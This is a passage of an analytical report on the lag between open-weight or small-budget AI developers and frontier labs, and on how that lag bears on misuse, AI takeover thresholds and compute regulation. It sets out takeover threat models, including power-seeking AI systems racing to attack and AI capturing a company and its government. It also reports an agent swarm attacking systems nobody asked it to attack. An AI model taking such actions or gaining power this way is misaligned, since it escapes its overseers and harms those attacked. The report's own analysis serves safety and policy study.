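The lag looks similar when measured by the length of task a model can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data. The leading closed models could therefore do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the leading open ones, whereas the calculation for the $5 million team gave a tenfold difference.

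### Private tests and hacking skills

The measured lag depends heavily on whether developers could prepare for the test. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

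| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (translating software between programming languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so at least that score was genuine. CAISI had also committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The results may differ because DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known benchmarks, because it reported the tests on which the model did best, or because the private tests require skills in which the model is weaker. Epoch AI says its four-month average may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

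*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses AISI's own hacking tests. It puts leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model in mid-2026 was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI gave it 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

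AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

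All these lags measure the age of the closed models that followers have already matched, so they leave out any recent advance that nobody has matched yet. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its measured lag did not predict when open models would make the same jumps.

Kimi K3 had not done so three months later. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its average understates what a persistent attacker could get from it. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

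### Models that leaders have not released

Public comparisons measure a follower's lag from the date the leader released its model, but the leader may have had the model for months by then. Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI's o3 was published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. If the released version was no better than the December one, measuring from the release date understates a follower's lag behind o3 by nearly four months.

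The delay can also be short, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a month after its slightly weaker internal model of August 2026. Adding one to four months to Epoch AI's average would raise it to five to eight months. But two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and Anthropic had still not released its stronger November model by early December.

Followers also delay releasing their models. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Release dates therefore misstate the real gap between companies only by the difference between the two groups' delays. Leaders probably delay longer, since they have more reason to keep a dangerous or commercially valuable model private, so their real lead is probably larger than release dates suggest.

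### Why the followers stay so close

The companies behind these models are much richer than the $5 million team. At the late-2026 price, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations would cost about $18 million, nearly four times the team's budget. That run is about a tenth the size of a 10^26-operation run. With the central growth rates, the formula gives a lag of 10 months for a tenfold difference, compared with 16 months for the team.

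These companies can also afford many more experiments than the team, though they have much less money than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

Followers can also save on research by copying. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the leaders also copy from everyone else.

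If a training run lasts three months, a company that starts copying a rival's method on the day the rival releases its model will be at least three months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot had probably done much of the training before Fable 5.1 came out.

Distillation gives followers an advantage that leaders can't get, because it transfers ability from a stronger model (the teacher) to a weaker one (the student). In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so followers instead send the teacher many difficult questions, keep the good answers, and train the student to predict those answers token by token. The student avoids most of the trial and error that the teacher needed to find them.

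AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. A teacher model can also grade answers, which provides the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude do this using a list of criteria.

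Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September 2026. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

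Epoch AI guesses that distillation can replace several times as much training compute, but probably not ten times as much. A threefold saving shortens the calculated lag by ln(3) ÷ ln(g × e), or about five months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's calculated lag would then fall from 10 months to 5, close to what Epoch AI measured and somewhat below CAISI's figure. The formula passes this check, but the check isn't very demanding, because a twofold saving would give 7 months and a fivefold saving 3, and most of the measured lags would fit either.

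A small group can use distillation too. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Buying that many tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million would cost $200,000, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them would cost about $1,500 at the late-2026 price. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost $5 million at Astra's price, the team's whole budget. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so the team would also risk losing its account.

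Distilled models still need to be fairly large to perform well. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 73% on a mathematics exam, but a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 29%. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning for more varied tasks. If a leader keeps its best model private, followers have to distill from a weaker one.

### Results from groups with small budgets

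The best-documented test of a small budget is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025 with its training data and code as well as its parameters. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, according to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. That is 1.4 million chip-hours, or $3.8 million at the late-2026 price. The $5 million team could have paid for this run, but not if it also had to spend $3 million on staff. Ai2 differs from that team because it had already built earlier Olmo models, and the $3.8 million excludes its staff and experiments.

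Among open models of similar size, Olmo 3 beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was 14 months older, and came close to Qwen 3, which was seven months older. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the project's team, says fully open models must be competitive and not just repeat what others released 6 to 12 months before.

The lag behind the frontier was longer. In December 2025, Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* introduced an improved version of the model, Olmo 3.1. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 81% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 80%. R1 was then almost 11 months old and had been 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. Olmo 3.1 was therefore about 15 months behind the closed frontier, if the exam is a fair guide to its general ability.

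It probably isn't, because reasoning training helps most with problems like these. On MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, Olmo 3.1 scored 86.4%, the same as GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months earlier. A model with only 32 billion parameters has limited room for facts, and Epoch AI notes that small distilled models often do badly on tests of recall.

Applied to Olmo, the formula gives a lag of 17 months at the central growth rates, because a 10^26 run takes 69.4 million chip-hours, 50 times as many as Olmo did. That is within the 15 to 33 months from the two exams. However, Epoch AI says that Ai2's methods included distillation. If distillation cut the compute Olmo needed by a factor of three, the formula would give only 13 months, less than either exam suggests. The difference may be because Ai2 lacked some of the leaders' unpublished methods. A lag of 1.3 years for the $5 million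 team is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

Other publicly funded projects have done less well. A Swiss consortium used public supercomputers to train Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that Olmo 3 outperformed Apertus on reasoning, comprehension and long documents, so Apertus was probably even further behind the frontier than Olmo 3.

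University researchers have come closest to the leaders on narrow problems. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI, although DeepMind had published little about how the model worked. AlphaFold was cheap to train, so the team needed expertise more than money.

Groups like these may also have little interest in matching the frontier. At the end of November 2026, Ai2 released models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, built for researchers with modest computing resources (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*). A group that cared only about catching up might get closer to the frontier with the same money.

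## Deciding whether an absolute level or a lead over rivals matters

A $5 million team that copies known methods could start training its own version of a late-2026 frontier model between 2029 and 2032. The leaders would have reached that level 2.6 to 5.5 years earlier. How worrying this is depends on whether a takeover requires an absolute level of capability or a lead over rivals.

An absolute threshold is a level of capability that would be enough to take control of the world regardless of what anyone else had. If one exists, what matters is when the team can afford to reach it, and falling costs will eventually let many other groups reach it too. If a takeover instead requires crossing a relative threshold, meaning a lead over rivals and defenders, the team's lag matters. A group that is years behind couldn't take over, even if its model would have seemed impressive in 2026.

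In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can track how close anyone is to human-level AI by watching the few largest projects, but to stop novices from making smallpox it has to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI capability, which gets harder every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the enrichment plants at first, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land would have enough uranium in the soil. She says her argument covers misuse by people, not takeover by AI systems.

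### Control and devastation

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the clearest case for an absolute threshold. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion using only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Owning a better bomb than everyone else would not have protected anybody. He hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing attacks and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

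His argument depends on how many people have the technology, because he expects a small fraction of them to use it even if doing so badly harms them. Suppose that each year, one in a thousand groups with the capability would try to use it this way. If five companies have the capability, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 0.5%. With 1,000 groups it is 63%, and with 10,000 an attempt is almost certain. Falling costs can therefore create the danger by giving more groups the capability, even if people's motives don't change.

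The damage from each attack matters too. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years.

But only one group can control the world, even if thousands could devastate it. If two groups pass an absolute threshold for takeover, the result depends on which acts first. Bostrom describes a similar situation, "safe first strike", in which missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacks first then survives almost unharmed, so each side has a strong reason to attack first.

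For control to depend on an absolute level of capability, there would also have to be a weakness that rivals with equal or better AI could not repair in time. That is a lot to assume, so control seems more likely to depend on a lead over rivals, and devastation on an absolute level.

### Who crosses an absolute threshold first

Even if the danger begins at an absolute level of capability, the small group is unlikely to be the first danger, because the leaders normally reach any new level first. The table shows how many years after late 2026 each would cross the threshold. It uses the central growth rates and assumes that the small group can spend all $5 million on its final run.

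| Effective compute needed, compared with the late-2026 frontier | Leaders cross | $5 million team crosses | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Already there | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 1.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 times | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |

The interval grows because the leaders keep raising their spending and the team doesn't. The last two rows depend on current trends continuing longer than anyone can be confident they will, but the order would change only if the team found a much better method or the leaders stopped.

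If the level is enough for a takeover, the leaders could have taken over years before the team reached it, and so could an AI system that one of them had built and lost control of. The team's arrival adds a new danger only if nobody has taken over by then. That is quite possible. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) notes that a group able to take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

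These intervals also assume that the team trains its own model. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by two to eight months. If the leaders or their closest followers release the weights of a model above the threshold, the team can have it within months, and so can anyone else able to rent a few dozen chips.

### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo uses history to estimate how large a technological lead a takeover requires. He thinks a 30-year lead was probably not enough to conquer the world for much of human history, but was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, when technology changed faster. He then supposes that AI will transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Dividing 30 years by those factors gives a required lead of 0.3 to 3 years.

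On that estimate, the $5 million team could not take over, because it is 1.3 years behind the leaders in late 2026 and would be 3.0 years behind five years later. The leaders might have a decisive advantage over the team, but it is much less clear that any of them has one over its closest rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days, or about 0.2 years, behind the public frontier when its parameters came out. The leaders' unreleased models may add a few months to that gap.

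Kokotajlo originally argued that a company could plausibly keep such a lead for several years, but later found a mistake in his reasoning. Suppose a company has secret ideas that its rivals would need three years to discover. If everyone's research became ten times faster, the rivals would need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need ten times as many secrets.

He compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars, the second car will be much less than three seconds behind by the end. The wind stands for public discoveries, which speed up every project. Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument supported almost the opposite conclusion from the original,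 at least when progress is spread across many projects. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of the transformation would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A reader asked whether such an advantage depends on how many ideas, rather than years, a project is ahead, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. The difference matters for the running example because faster algorithmic progress would shorten the team's lag but leave the leaders' training run 38 times larger. Anyone applying a relative threshold should therefore also compare what the two models can do.

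The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Bostrom writes that spies helped the Soviet project, but that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, participants disagreed about whether the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate the world. One thought it could have bombed Soviet cities and replenished its supply of bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace, who led the discussion, added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have struggled to.

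The participants also discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men overthrew two empires. Others pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the invaders. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war. The conquests are still better evidence for a relative threshold than for an absolute one, because the same men could hardly have conquered France, whose soldiers had similar weapons.

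### Why size matters as well as time

A small group might be ahead in technology and still lack the resources to use its lead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in Grace's discussion, considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that even if it became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A $5 million team would have to become 220,000 times more productive to produce 1% of world output, about $1.1 trillion a year.

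Another participant had argued that a project could steal what it needed, or would need to control only a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal from the rest of the world and get away with it. He made an exception for very fast changes in capability, especially unexpected ones. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly have 90% if the resources it owned turned out to be the only ones that mattered.

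Christiano later agreed that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, according to Kokotajlo, but he didn't extend this to companies. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight its government, because it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company by then. This is the best argument that a small organisation could use a lead, but the organisation would still need to have one.

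*Decisive Economic Advantage* gives another reason why a group that matches a developer's model may still trail the developer. It distinguishes catching up in capability from catching up in economic results, and considers whether an early lead could grow through the economy instead of shrinking. In the running example, the team would have one model, while the leaders would have large data centres and years of revenue from earlier models.

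### The race between attack and defence

A lead is useful to an attacker only if the attack is ready before the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, turn this into a simple model of two power-seeking AI systems. The first starts preparing its attack as soon as it is capable of one. The second becomes capable later and starts preparing its defence then. The first system prevails if

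attack time < lag + defence time.

In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes about 6 days to prepare and the defence about 3, so the first system is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack takes about 30 and the defence still about 3. The first system's chance of winning is then about 0.3%, because the second system is usually ready with 12 days to spare.

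For a small group that attacks after the leaders have reached the same level, the lag works in the defenders' favor. They can start preparing when the leaders get there, so the group succeeds only if

lag + attack time < defence time.

In the central case, the $5 million team reaches the late-2026 frontier two years after the leaders. If its attack takes three months, defenders have had two and a quarter years to prepare.

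Toner calls this kind of interval an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. Her rough examples of how to use it are helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, building the best available AI into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. The buffer can start before the leaders finish the dangerous model, so better forecasts lengthen it. A delay before anyone publishes an equivalent model also lengthens it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

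Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how the group gets its model. Suppose an overhaul of hospital computer systems takes two years. If attackers have to train their own models, as the $5 million team does, the hospitals finish three months before the attack. If attackers can download a model that is equally capable at hacking after six months and need another three months to use it, the hospitals are exposed for 15 months. Toner writes that a capability often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. Epoch AI measured even shorter lags for gaming cards, of 6 to 12 months.

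Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail, because several new threats could arrive at once or the necessary changes could prove too difficult. But she argues that a permanent ban on dangerous capabilities would become ever more intrusive and ever less effective, so a limited delay is more useful if people use it to strengthen defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, while better defences can be spread across society.

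### How much a stronger defender can do

Having more resources than the attacker doesn't guarantee a successful defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model this for software flaws that the defender doesn't know about, called zero-days. Suppose a system has N flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, and both search at random, the expected number of zero-days left for the attacker is

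A × (N − D) ÷ N,

as long as neither side has found every flaw. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has already found and closed a fraction D ÷ N of them.

The leaders' budget for a training run is 38 times the team's. Suppose that defenders with the leaders' help can also put 38 times as much effort as the team into searching a system with 1,000 flaws. The last column shows what happens if the leaders don't share their models and defenders can only match the team's effort.

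| Flaws the team finds | Zero-days left if defenders search 38 times as hard | Zero-days left if defenders only match the team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 19.6 |
| 27 | 0 | 26.3 |

In the middle column, the defenders have the same 38-fold advantage throughout, yet the attacker does better at first as both sides' tools improve. When the two sides have found few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, further improvement helps them much more. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long front and a large one can fill them. They conclude that better tools for finding flaws may help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

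The model leaves out the new flaws that come with new code. Defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, although many organisations take a long time to install repairs. On the other hand, two sides using similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

### Leaders who don't use their lead for defence

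The situation in the last column of the table is a realistic possibility. Pilz and colleagues warn that leading developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them. A system that protects a computer network may need access to sensitive data and permission to act without human approval. One that detects AI-driven manipulation may have to read private messages. If the leaders' best model is hard to control, using it for defence could be more dangerous than the attack it is meant to stop.

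A relative threshold should therefore compare the attacker with the protection actually in place. Suppose the $5 million team has the equivalent of a two-year-old frontier model, and a hospital last checked its software with a model that is now three years old. The team is two years behind the leaders but a year ahead of the hospital. It might do the hospital serious damage, even though to take over the world it would eventually have to contend with the leaders' own systems.

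Leaders can also respond after an attack has begun. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with a lot of computing power can run many more copies of its model than a small group can, even if the models are equally good. This helps only against attacks slow enough to notice and stop.

### Attacks that better AI may not stop

In some kinds of conflict, more investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is missiles fired at a ship. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

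Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A),

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose every unstopped missile hits, each interceptor works half the time, and the defender fires five for every missile. About 3% of the missiles get through. That is 0.3 hits on average from 10 missiles, but 31 from 1,000. The defender still has five times as many weapons, but the ship is now certain to sink.

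The defender could escape this pattern only by filling the air around the ship with so many interceptors that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think it may be possible against swarms of small drones, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

Biology may be more like the missile case. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A cure would also need testing, production and delivery, and a better model doesn't remove all of those delays. A lead over rivals would then offer little protection, and a fixed level of capability could be enough for devastation. Defenders would have to rely more on measures that don't require a better model, such as controls on laboratory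 equipment and DNA synthesis.

Even in this case, a group that could cause devastation would not necessarily gain control. Bostrom includes extortionists among the people who might use nuclear weapons if they were easy to make, but a group would struggle to rule the world with a threat that thousands of others could also make.

### A threshold that moves

Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause destruction, and closes when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, it stays open unless the dangerous technology is lost. A capability that would have been enough for a successful attack when the leaders first reached it can therefore become insufficient as defences improve.

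Suppose the effective compute needed for an attack starts at the late-2026 frontier and then changes by a factor of m each year. In the waiting-time formula, this replaces e with e ÷ m. The table gives the wait in years for the $5 million team, with e at its central value of just under 6. The last column assumes the team must also pay for staff and experiments, at MiniMax's ratio.

| Effective compute needed for an attack | All $5 million for the run | After staff and experiments |
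|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Stays the same | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Doubles each year | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Quadruples each year | 9.1 | 15 |
| Rises sixfold or more each year | Never | Never |

The second row is an absolute threshold. It would be a relative one if the requirement rose about 15-fold a year, keeping pace with the leaders. Many real threats probably lie between the two. Defence wins if the requirement rises faster than the team can improve, even if the team doesn't fall further behind every year.

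The speed at which defences will improve is much harder to estimate than the price of chips. It will probably differ between computer security, where a patch can reach millions of machines in days, and public health, where a new vaccine has to reach people one at a time. The requirement could also fall. Toner mentions that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer at once.

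## Judging what happens if leaders slow down or stop

The lag calculations assume that the leaders keep advancing. If they slowed down, by choice or because a law required it, the $5 million team might catch up, depending on what the leaders stopped doing.

In the original running example, the leaders' run costs $140 million, 28 times what the team can spend. If the leaders freeze their spending at that level but both sides keep adopting the same improvements in chips and algorithms, the leaders' advantage in effective compute stays at 28-fold. With h = 1.4 and a = 3, the team remains 2.3 years behind for as long as the freeze lasts.

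If the leaders instead stop at a fixed level of capability, the team reaches that level after the waiting time T, which is also 2.3 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but the leaders do much of that research. If algorithms stopped improving everywhere, the team could only wait for cheaper chips, and T would be ln(28) ÷ ln(1.4), or about ten years.

If the limit were instead on the number of operations in each run, the leaders would still benefit from better algorithms but not from cheaper chips, while the team would benefit from both. The team would catch up after the same ten years, but by then both groups would be training models far more capable than today's.

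The table gives the number of years until the team catches up. The last two columns use the $190 million price, with h = 1.49 and a = 4.

| What the leaders do | Original example | Late-2026 price | Late-2026 price, after staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze spending | Never | Never | Never |
| Stop at a fixed capability while algorithms keep improving | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Stop, and algorithms stop improving too | 9.9 | 9.1 | 15 |
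| Limit each run to 10^26 operations | 9.9 | 9.1 | 15 |

The leaders could also slow down without stopping. If their effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, the team catches up after

t = ln(S ÷ B) ÷ ln(e ÷ G).

With the late-2026 values, the leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year and the team's about sixfold. The leaders could therefore slow to sixfold growth without the team ever catching up. If the leaders slowed to threefold growth, the team would catch up after 5.3 years. If they slowed to twofold growth, it would take 3.3 years, and both would then have ten times the effective compute of the late-2026 frontier.

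Richer followers would catch up much sooner. A company whose training run is a tenth the size of the leaders', as DeepSeek V4 Pro's was, would reach their level about 15 months after they stopped. If distillation cut the computation it needed by a factor of three, it would take only eight months. The $500 million start-up could match a 10^26-operation run immediately. If any of these companies published its model's parameters, the $5 million team could download them instead of waiting to train its own. A halt that applied only to the leaders would therefore provide much less time than the table suggests.

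### Compute thresholds in law

Existing laws allow developers to train models of any size, but require extra scrutiny of those trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

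Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. A high threshold also exempts developers with little money. But training compute is only a rough guide to risk, so they recommend it as a first filter. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold before deciding which safeguards to require.

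Heim and Koessler would count only the computation used in pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That advice no longer works well, because reinforcement learning now produces much of the difference between models. The preamble to the AI Act suggests also counting later training and the generation of synthetic data, which makes more sense now.

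A fixed threshold covers more models every year. To predict how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training computation among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most training computation went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

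| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also forecasts rapid growth, from about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80 models. Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training compute, so they could be too high for the 10^26 threshold if other developers have kept most of their models below it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

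The number of models covered would stay manageable if the threshold rose with the frontier. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

But even a fixed threshold misses models that reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a rising one would miss more of them. If a is 4, then after about 20 months, matching the late-2026 frontier will take fewer than 10^25 operations. In the central case, the $5 million team starts its run at the end of 2028 and needs 6 × 10^24 operations. Its model would be below both the European and Californian thresholds, although it would be as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2026.

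A threshold would have to fall fourfold a year to keep covering the same capability. It would have to rise about as fast as the largest training runs, which have historically grown around fivefold a year, to keep covering roughly the same number of models. If both thresholds started at the same level, they would be 20-fold apart after one year. The falling threshold suits a danger that begins at an absolute level of capability, such as help with making a pathogen, but it would bring ever smaller developers under the law. If the danger depends on a lead over rivals, the rising threshold is more suitable.

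In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules for companies whose models exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators.

Under this proposal, the $5 million team would be exempt whatever it trained, and so would the $500 million start-up, even if it matched the frontier. These exemptions keep the burden on the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but do little about those that reach it later. To limit the harm from later developers, Anthropic relies mainly on the second half of its framework, which asks governments to make biological and computer attacks harder to carry out, wherever the capability comes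 from. Anthropic also concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computation, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. Such a threshold would cover efficient models, but a regulator couldn't be sure which models were above it until somebody had trained and tested them.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

By late 2026, some leaders of AI companies wanted to go beyond scrutiny and limit the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could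 greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in training infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and place outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, inside companies. He also wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

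The running example shows why he wants others to slow down too. If the leaders stopped for one year and algorithms kept improving, their 38-fold advantage over the $5 million team would shrink to about 6-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would be only 1.7-fold behind. A one-year stop could therefore nearly eliminate the leaders' advantage over a large Chinese developer, though the small team would still be behind.

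How a company slows down also affects the groups trailing it. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov mentions a large pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. At the late-2026 price, that would cost nearly $3 billion. Delaying such a run keeps the frontier from advancing for a while but frees chips for research. If the company uses them to find better algorithms and those algorithms spread, the delay could speed up small groups.

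Pachocki's proposal for common limits avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to go below a given pretraining loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. A company couldn't get around this limit with a more efficient algorithm, but it could with extra reinforcement learning, which leaves pretraining loss unchanged.

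In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the research itself. Each company would log everything its chips do and classify the work by whether it makes AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the results. The company would have to keep work on capabilities below a fixed share of its computing. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its chips for such work moves most of those chips to serving customers and safety research.

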